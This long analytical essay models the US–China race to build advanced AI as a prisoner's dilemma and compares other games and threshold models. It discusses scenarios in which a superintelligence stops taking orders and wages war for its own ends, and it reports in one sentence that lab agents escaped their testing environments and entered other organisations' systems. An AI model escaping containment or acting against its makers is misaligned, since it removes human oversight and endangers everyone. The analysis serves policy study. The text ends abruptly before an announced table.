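# The prisoner's dilemma between states racing to build advanced AI, and whether signing a treaty can end it

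## The race, the war that is feared and the prisoner's dilemma

Writers on international politics often describe the competition between states to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Alex Capri, who lectures on trade and technology at the National University of Singapore, applied the label to the United States and China in a February essay quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He wrote that both countries would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up so as not to fall victim to the other. If he is right, a treaty to stop racing looks like the obvious way out, which raises the question of why the two governments don't sign one.

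The United States and China have agreed on little so far, and nothing they have announced obliges anyone to slow down. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump announced afterwards that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or date. The two governments have also agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). With President Putin of Russia, they issued a "joint declaration towards peace", which covers nuclear weapons in language that the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls modest and non-committal. New START, the last treaty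 that put binding limits on American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February.

The racers in late 2026 are, for most purposes, two states and a handful of companies. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, similarly said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon sits with two countries and a limited number of firms (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. Leaders care about a gap of that size because they expect the winner's prize to be very large. They fear or hope that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI big enough to let one state overpower the others. Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", CBS News reports. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more defensive reason, that an American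 lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese developers are also racing to make other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing's policy favours.

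### Three forms of existential-level war

An existential-level war is a war that could end a state's existence for good, or humanity's. "Could" matters here, since a fight over AI might also stay small. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguishes three ways in which AI might bring such a war about. All three involve superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, which is a much looser sense.)

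In a war of domination, which Draper calls an "ASI-enabled war", a state gets artificial superintelligence (ASI) and uses it to subdue everyone else. The system does what its owners ask, which might include planning the campaign, designing weapons or running cyberattacks. It would probably rely in large part on weapons that already exist, including nuclear and biological ones. The owners might not need to fight much if the threat were enough to make the others give in. Their lead might be short, however. Draper cites a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the runner-up took between about one month and 60 months to catch up. A leader who expects a short lead has a reason to use it before it disappears.

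A war to stop a rival could come earlier, because it doesn't require anyone to have built a superintelligence. One state only has to believe that another is about to succeed, and judge that fighting now is better than living under the winner later. Draper lists this "pre-emptive war against an emerging ASI" among the things a peace treaty should prevent, but concentrates on the other two forms of war. That seems a pity, since this is the only one of the three that today's governments could fight with today's weapons.

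Draper uses the term "ASI-directed war" for a war that an AI system itself wages for its own ends rather than a government's. Draper adds that a war of domination could turn into this if a state builds a superintelligence to fight for it, gives it authority over weapons, and then finds that the system has stopped taking orders.

Loss of control is a separate danger from war, although people often conflate the two. It means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A war that an AI system wages on its own requires loss of control, more or less by definition. But the two forms of war that states choose do not require it, and a system could escape its makers' control and do enormous harm without anything resembling a war.

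A treaty against war would not necessarily end the race. If the United States and China promised never to attack each other and kept that promise, they could still race, and a laboratory could still build a system that nobody can stop. If they instead promised to stop building more capable systems and kept that promise, the risk of losing control would fall. They would also have less reason to fight a war of domination or a war to stop a rival, though they could still go to war over the South China Sea. The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen is narrower than either of these. According to him, Trump and Xi accept that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That rule does not cover the laboratories, where many of the people who worry about loss of control expect the trouble to begin. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in the same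 month that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* presents his warning as a further concern alongside the military agreement.

### The race as a table of payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later retold it as a story about two prisoners, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other, and the name comes from his version.

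In the version for states, each of two governments can either race towards advanced AI or restrain itself (game theorists would say "defect" or "cooperate"). Each chooses without knowing the other's choice and cares only about its own result. There are four possible outcomes, scored here for each government from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
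| United States races | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. A state that races alone gets a 4 because it can expect the decisive advantage. If both states hold back, each gets a 3, because neither can dominate the other and neither runs the dangers of the race. If both race, each gets a 2, because neither can count on winning, both have a reason to take shortcuts on safety, and both live with the risk of war and of loss of control. A state that holds back while its rival races gets a 1, the worst result. It faces a rival with a decisive advantage, and its restraint doesn't even make it safe, because the rival might still lose control of its own system.

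In the table, if China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so Washington doesn't need to guess what Beijing will do. Game theorists call a move dominant if it is best for a player whatever the other player does. The table is symmetrical, so racing is dominant for China too. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

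Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its own move alone. If one state switches to restraint while the other keeps racing, it drops from 2 to 1. The other outcomes are not equilibria. Under mutual restraint, a state that switches to racing rises from 3 to 4, and when only one state races, the other rises from 1 to 2 by joining in. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both states than mutual restraint.

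This reasoning does not depend on distrust, although the analysts who spoke to CBS News blame mutual distrust for much of the danger. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, trust would not help. If the American government were certain that China would hold back, it would get its highest payoff, 4, by racing. Talking alone would not help either, because it does not change the payoffs in the table. The prisoners in Tucker's story would have the same reasons to testify if they shared a cell instead of being held separately.

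Capri's description covers only half of the dilemma. A state that speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other is choosing 2 over 1. The dilemma also needs each state to choose 4 over 3, that is, to want to win even against a rival that has stopped. Some of what American leaders say does sound like that. But a government that only fears losing would be playing a different game, one in which trust matters a great deal.

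### The argument for a treaty

With the table in place, the case for a treaty comes down to five premises.

1. Racing is each state's best move, whatever the other does.
2. So both states race.
3. Mutual racing risks a catastrophe that both rank below mutual restraint.
4. So both have reason to want a binding agreement.
5. A signed treaty can bind them.

If all five premises hold, the two states should sign, and signing should end the race. Each premise looks plausible but is open to some doubt.

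The first depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. Americans usually worry that if the United States slows down, China will keep its pace and take the lead. ChinaTalk disputes this. Chinese laboratories save a great deal of effort by following close behind American ones, for instance by learning from the outputs of American models, and the article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. The article concludes that limits on what American companies may use, such as computing power, would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. If so, an American government that restrained alone might do a good deal better than the table's 1. However, this estimate is about slowing down rather than stopping, and it doesn't reassure China, which has no lead to protect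 it if it restrains alone.

The table also allows only two moves, and governments have more. In the CBS News article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for "AI safety in parallel", under which each country keeps advancing the technology while reducing its risks for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other does. Countries don't need a treaty for precautions that are worth taking alone, so the dilemma applies only to those that would make a country fall behind in the race.

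The third premise is about what leaders believe. Even if the race is extremely dangerous, a government that does not think so would see no reason to prefer restraint. Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology. Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" in September, then said of superintelligence in November that "it may be too super". It is hard to tell from these remarks how Trump would rank the four outcomes, or whether his ranking would stay the same.

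As for the fourth, two states can both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and still disagree about what counts as restraint. The table gives each state 3 for mutual restraint, but a freeze at present levels would leave the United States ahead. According to Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, China's government sees the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also doubts that a "grand international agreement" is the right way to approach the Chinese side.

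The more serious problem is a tension between premises 1 and 5. Racing is best "whatever the other does", which includes keeping a treaty. Suppose both governments sign one and the payoffs stay the same. If China keeps the treaty, the United States gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If China breaks the treaty, the United States gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it too. China faces the same choice. The same payoffs therefore give each state a reason to want a treaty and a reason to break it, and each would most like a treaty that binds only the other.

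A defender of the argument can reply that premise 1 describes the world before the treaty, and that a good treaty changes the payoffs. Perhaps inspectors would make cheating hard to hide, or a penalty would push the reward for racing alone below 3. This reply is fair, and it makes the five premises consistent. But the treaty would then depend on the inspectors and the penalty rather than the signature, unless governments give some weight to a legal promise in itself. The reply is also not quite enough, because even if racing alone were worth less than 3, a state that expected the other to cheat would still race, to get 2 rather than 1. Each state would therefore need some assurance about the other as well as a penalty for itself.

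The Shenzhen agreement on human control of military AI shows the difficulty on a small scale. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that waits for a human to approve each major operation may lose time to one that doesn't, so each side is somewhat tempted to let the machine decide while the other waits. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

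## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The first premise of the argument for a treaty, that racing is each state's best move whatever the other does, depends on how governments rank the four possible outcomes. If a government doesn't rank them as in the prisoner's dilemma, it is playing a different game, and racing may not be its dominant move. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an article in a student journal, bases its theory on this point. In that theory, the payoffs determine which game two AI rivals are in, and the game gives some idea of how likely they are to cooperate.

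### Other games with the same outcomes

Three other rankings matter for the AI race. Each column below shows one state's payoffs, with 4 again the best and 1 the worst.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each player's top two outcomes are swapped. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. The United States does best by matching China, so racing is no longer dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual racing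 are both equilibria, and although both states prefer the first, they can get stuck in the second. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. However, the "stag" they have in mind is partly the benefit of avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating. Two governments could share that benefit and still race to superintelligence.

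In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the AI race works this way, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both states, so a state does better to hold back if its rival races (2 rather than 1) and to race if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3). In each of the two equilibria, one state races and the other holds back, so each has a reason to look as if it will never hold back. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it thought that life under a dominant rival would be bad but survivable, and that a race between two states would probably kill everyone.

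Deadlock is the simplest of the four. Each state prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small and the benefits of AI are large. Racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but there is no dilemma because neither state would prefer that both stop.

The stag hunt and chicken therefore contradict the first premise of the argument for a treaty. Deadlock is consistent with the first premise but contradicts the third, that both states prefer mutual restraint to the dangers of mutual racing. Someone who says "this isn't a prisoner's dilemma" could mean that a treaty is easier than people think or that nobody needs one.

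The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose the United States has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and China has those of a stag hunt. The United States races whatever China does. China prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it can see that the United States will race, so it races too. Both states therefore race even if only one of them would rather win against a rival that has stopped than stop as well.

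### How sure a state must be of the other

In a stag hunt, a state's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. The level of confidence needed can be calculated with simple algebra.

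The payoffs so far only rank the outcomes, but weighing risks requires numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the numbers in the table do this, and let p be the probability that the American government assigns to China choosing to restrain.

- Restraining is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), which comes to 1 + 3p.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p.

Restraining is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, which means that p, the probability that the other state restrains, must be at least one half. An American government that thought China was 40% likely to restrain would therefore race, even though it preferred mutual restraint to every other outcome.

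The threshold depends on the payoffs. Let a be what a state loses by racing when its rival restrains (mutual restraint minus racing alone), and let b be what it loses by restraining when its rival races (mutual racing minus restraining alone). The threshold is b / (a + b). In the example, a and b are both 1, so the threshold is one half. If restraining alone were worth −7 instead of 1, b would be 9 and the state would need to be 90% sure that its rival would restrain. So a stag hunt can be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma when governments are afraid enough of being left behind.

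In a prisoner's dilemma the same sum puts racing one point ahead however sure the state is. In chicken, confidence has the opposite effect to the one it has in a stag hunt. Restraining is worth 2 + p and racing is worth 1 + 3p, so a state races once it thinks its rival more than 50% likely to hold back. A believable promise of restraint from Beijing would make an American government stop in a stag hunt and speed up in a game of chicken. (Whether a promise could be believable is a further problem.)

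### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most developed case for the stag hunt in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that would make a race to AGI worth running, then examine what else those assumptions imply.

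One assumption is that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that builds it. They argue that this would require a sudden leap in capabilities, since gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up or step in. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no rival can dominate a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other assumption is that governments understand all this, behave rationally and put their own survival first.

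Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions imply three dangers. First, a rival that sees a decisive advantage coming might go to war to prevent it. Second, the assumptions make losing control of the system worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could overpower every army in the world could also overpower its makers' army. It would be more likely because a sudden leap leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race draws resources away from that work. (They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.) Third, even a state that won the race and kept control would have given a few people a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so a government that said it was racing to protect democracy might end up destroying it.

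If leaders accept this, a state that races alone does not get the best outcome. It trades a world without superintelligence for a gamble in which it might win a great prize or might lose everything, along with everyone else. When the gamble is bad enough, racing alone is worse for the state than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) is one of the papers that model numerically when the game changes.

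Fear of losing to China raises b, so a state must be more confident that its rival will stop racing before it will stop too. The fear doesn't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that has stopped won't win.

Katzke and Futerman's own example shows that this can be enough to keep the race going. In it, the United States will soon be able to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. That would lead either to loss of control or to a decisive advantage for China, and the United States regards these as equally disastrous. Since racing lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, a government that cares only about survival will race.

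With the numbers in this example, the United States would restrain only if it were more than 90% sure that China would. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs that favour restraint much more: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Here a is 8 and b is 1, so a state would restrain if it were more than one-ninth, or about 11%, sure that the other would. Both cases are stag hunts, but a vague hint of Chinese restraint would be enough in the second, while hardly anything less than inspectors in the data centres would be enough in the first.

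Katzke and Futerman are on the optimistic side of this range. They argue that inspection could be far from perfect, because the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will restrain itself. This isn't quite right, because the confidence needed depends on how much worse it is to race alone than to restrain together, and on how much worse it is to restrain alone than to race together. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 9.9, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. Mutual restraint is then ten times as good as mutual racing, yet a state would still have to be about 91% sure that its rival would restrain itself. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred not to build superintelligence. The game would still be a stag hunt in that case, but imperfect inspection might not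 be enough.

The three dangers may also not weigh equally on everyone. The danger to democracy gives Americans a reason to hesitate, but a government that already concentrates power in one party has less democracy to lose. Even in a democracy, the leader who decides whether to race might be one of the few people who would end up in control. Katzke and Futerman model the state as a single actor that wants to survive, but a leader's interests may differ from the state's.

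Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also reject the first premise. They contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, is the rational choice for each state. But each state controls only its own move, so neither can choose mutual restraint alone. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state once it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. The second part of their article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a state would not have to take its rival's restraint on trust.

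### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". On this view, the United States and its allies have to build superintelligence first or live at the mercy of a government that does.

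If China is going to race anyway, racing may well be the right policy, in a stag hunt as much as in a prisoner's dilemma. Some advocates of racing recognise how damaging the race is but say that an American victory is the best outcome available because cooperation is so unlikely. They think that p is low, and they dispute the fifth premise, that a signed treaty can bind the two states, rather than defend the first. It is useful to ask any advocate of racing whether the United States should continue if it knew for certain that China had stopped. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Someone who values that power for its own sake would probably answer yes, while someone who only fears Chinese cheating would answer no.

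An article in Lawfare disputes that "we must win" follows from "losing would be terrible". It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since cooperation could let both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance of power. That might reassure two governments that fear each other, but it would do much less to reassure anyone who mainly worries about losing control of AI, because two superintelligences arriving together could be at least as hard to control as one.

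#### Catastrophe or defeat

Some writers think states will race even if they know how dangerous it is. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first. According to the article, ignoring the risk is rational because everyone would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would get the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the same idea into a formal model. The first state to deploy AGI gets nearly all its value if the system does what its makers intend, suffers the harm of a global catastrophe if it doesn't, and pays for the investment in both cases.

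The reasoning is sound as long as the rival is racing. If China is going to build a dangerous system anyway, the risk is largely the same whether or not the United States races, while the prize still depends on the American choice. But if China has stopped, the danger exists only if the United States creates it. The argument therefore shows that mutual racing is an equilibrium, which is true in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that no state is certain to race, and that rivals become substantially less likely to race when one state holds back. The paper leaves open what a state should do about a rival that would race no matter what.

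There is also a moral disagreement. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test vaporising the atmosphere. A government that felt this way about superintelligence would prefer holding back alone to having both sides race, as in the game of chicken, and could give way to a determined rival. Katzke and Futerman don't expect states to take humanity's point of view like this. They point out that a state cannot survive the end of humanity, but may still think its own defeat is more likely.

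#### Wanting to be ahead

A stronger defence of the first premise is that governments want to be ahead of their rivals, not only safe from them. In a simple model of this, a state's payoff is its own capability minus a weight times its rival's. Suppose a state's capability is 10 if it holds back and 15 if it races.

| | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 | 0 |
| Both restrain | 5 | −5 |
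| Both race | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| It restrains alone | 2.5 | −12.5 |

In both columns, racing adds 5 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does, so racing is dominant and the first premise holds. But only the right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. If the weight is below 1, a state gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint and the game is a deadlock. If the weight is above 1, a state loses more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own, so racing leaves both worse off. The formula therefore satisfies the first premise but may not satisfy the third.

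By itself, a payoff of this kind also has no term for catastrophe. If racing created a danger that lowered the state's payoff by more than the 5 points it gained, racing would no longer be dominant. Much of the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about how large that danger is and how much governments want to be ahead for its own sake. They assume that states mainly want to survive, but a state that wants supremacy might accept considerable danger to get it.

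*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the dilemma over AGI is permanent. Overfishing and climate change also look like prisoner's dilemmas at first, but the game changes once the damage is bad enough to make cooperation visibly worthwhile. With AGI, the article argues, the repeated encounters and visible consequences that could change the game come too late or not at all. That would explain why a prisoner's dilemma over AGI would last, but it doesn't establish that the states are in one. Some consequences have also become visible already. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* notes that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments in 2026 and got into other organisations' systems. Neither government has stopped racing as a result, though these accidents were small by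 the standards of the debate.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* takes a position between the two camps. A state that expects to share in the catastrophe it might cause by cheating has some reason not to cheat. But fear of catastrophe does not deter a state whose only aim in cheating is to reach AGI first, and stopping that kind of cheating requires some means of detecting it.​

### What governments appear to believe

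Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes, whether or not their ranking is wise. On 13 September 2026, a reporter at the Irish Open golf tournament asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and repeated that whoever wins AI wins, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* interprets the two remarks together as treating the winner's advantage as the largest possible.

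That may be a fair reading, but it doesn't show which game the two men think they are in. Both remarks compare winning with losing, and in all four games a state prefers racing alone to restraining alone. To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, we would need to know how Trump compares winning with both countries stopping, which he didn't address.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Mutual restraint would not achieve that, so a government that meant it literally would most want to race while the other side held back. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, gave a different reason in September for refusing to slow down. According to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026), he said that China had already rejected the idea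 and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise: "We don't have trust and we can't verify." Someone in a stag hunt would say this if he had too little confidence in the other side to risk restraint, but it is also a convenient reason for someone who wants to race anyway.

Chinese leaders have talked more about cooperation. The Indian Express reports that at the Washington summit in late September, Xi stressed that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, had told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation. These remarks would fit a stag hunt. But China is behind, so it has an obvious interest in talk that might slow the United States down. A government can also favour keeping AI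 under human control without giving up the race.

Public statements are also weak evidence of payoffs because governments with different rankings often have reason to say the same thing. A government in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rival to stop, so it gains by sounding ready to stop too. In a stag hunt, a government that is willing to stop might still talk tough to avoid being accused of weakness at home. Leaders also change what they say, as Trump did between September and November. Within the US government, Sacks, Bessent and Trump may each rank the outcomes differently, and it isn't clear whose ranking would decide the matter.

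Governments give up more when they act than when they speak, so their actions are somewhat better evidence. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that no real race was under way, since governments invested relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. That argument looks weaker now. MacCarthy describes an American government that uses export controls to decide who may have the most capable American models, and a Chinese government that is moving to make its own developers keep their best models closed. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, Washington moved within days of the Shenzhen summit to restrict remote access to advanced chips through data centres abroad.

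Yet this conduct does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma either, because two states in a stag hunt will also race if they distrust each other. MacCarthy thinks some of each side's controls come from fear that the other would use the models to attack its networks, which is a defensive motive. A serious offer to stop under inspection would be good evidence against deadlock, since a government that preferred mutual racing would not want the other side to accept. But it would not distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a state would rather both sides stop than both race. The games differ only in what a state would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped and that nobody would catch it racing, and neither government has been in that position.

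## How dangerous the race must be before restraint pays

The two governments' behaviour doesn't settle which game they are in, but a model can show which game a self-interested state would be in, depending on how bad it thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. Edward Roussel and six colleagues built such a model for *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the catastrophe it fears is bad enough compared with the prize for winning.

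### Roussel's model

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and one of them succeeds. Each decides once, at the start, whether to race or restrain. The outcome depends on five quantities.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. If W is 1, a state whose rival wins safely gets nothing. If W is 0, it does as well as the winner.
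- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares the harm with the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. C can be greater than 1, and the harm falls on both states, whichever of them built the system.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how much luck there is in who wins.
- The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner keeps control of what it has built. It is 1 for a state that restrains and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

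Safety slows a state down, so a state that races gives up 0.15 of safety and gains 0.15 of capability. Its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ)), where d is its capability lead after counting either state's gain from racing. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes winning nearly certain.

Writing r for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

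If the state that wins the race keeps control, it gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W; otherwise, both states lose C.

Roussel and colleagues then ask how large C must be before a state does better by restraining. There are two answers for each state, because it depends on what the rival does. Above the cooperation threshold, a state restrains if its rival restrains. Above the unilateral threshold, it restrains even if its rival races. If q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same move, and s is 0.85, the formulas are:

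- cooperation threshold = [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1
- unilateral threshold = [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Comparing C with both states' thresholds gives four possible "worlds". In "Safe Harmony", both states restrain, and in "Preemption", both race. "Trust" is the stag hunt. In "Subversion", only the laggard races.

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also the mixed case in which racing is dominant for only one of the two states.

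### Two equal rivals

Roussel and colleagues plot their thresholds as curves, but their formulas give exact figures. Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a restrained rival then wins about 82% of the time. The cooperation threshold is C ≈ 1.59 and the unilateral threshold is C ≈ 8.86. The payoffs below, calculated from the same formulas, show what happens on either side of each threshold.

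| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both restrain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It restrains alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

With W at 1, winning is worth 1 and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A government that thought the two equally bad would put C at 0. At the cooperation threshold, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is about one and a half times the drop from victory to defeat. That seems a low threshold if the catastrophe is human extinction. But a government that thinks defeat would be almost as bad as extinction would be below it, and would face a prisoner's dilemma.

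A state between the two thresholds still needs some confidence that its rival will restrain itself, and the stag hunt rule, b / (a + b), gives the amount. The state must be about 79% sure at C = 2, 48% at C = 3, and 13% at C = 6. Persuading leaders that the danger is greater therefore helps well before any of them would stop alone, because they need less assurance about their rival.

Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that races alone wins only about 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Their formula doesn't quite capture that, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. It would need a separate term for the possibility that nobody can build a superintelligence.

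A smaller prize also favors restraint. *Against racing to AGI* argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. If W is 0.7 and σ is again 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.81 and 5.91.

#### A leader and a laggard

If one state is well ahead, it will restrain at a lower C than the laggard will. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the lead Δ is 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that a laggard can gain by racing. If the laggard races and the leader restrains, the leader still wins about 62% of the time. The leader will restrain whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.35, but the laggard will race against a restrained leader until C reaches about 3.56, so between those two values only the laggard races.

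This case matters for the treaty because it reverses the usual American worry. The leader isn't restraining because it trusts anyone. It does so because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. A treaty between such states would have to change the laggard's mind, not the leader's. (The model doesn't say how many months of lead a Δ of 0.2 represents, so it can't tell us whether the United States is in this position.)

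Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more optimistic about laggards. In their model, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable. Roussel's formulas also imply that lower hostility helps, since a lower W makes the laggard more willing to show restraint. But they imply that weakness makes it less willing. The further behind a state is, the less it expects from a safe contest, so the catastrophe must be worse to deter it from racing. However, a very weak laggard is also unlikely to win and do any damage.

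### What the thresholds rest on

The figure of 1.59 depends heavily on the 15% risk, which nobody has measured, so it shouldn't be read as a real-world estimate. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a judgement somewhere in the middle of the results from surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of that severity, and an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These answers are about AI in general, but Roussel and colleagues use them as the risk that one racing state runs, and assume that a state which restrains itself runs no risk.

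The thresholds for two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, vary with the risk as follows.

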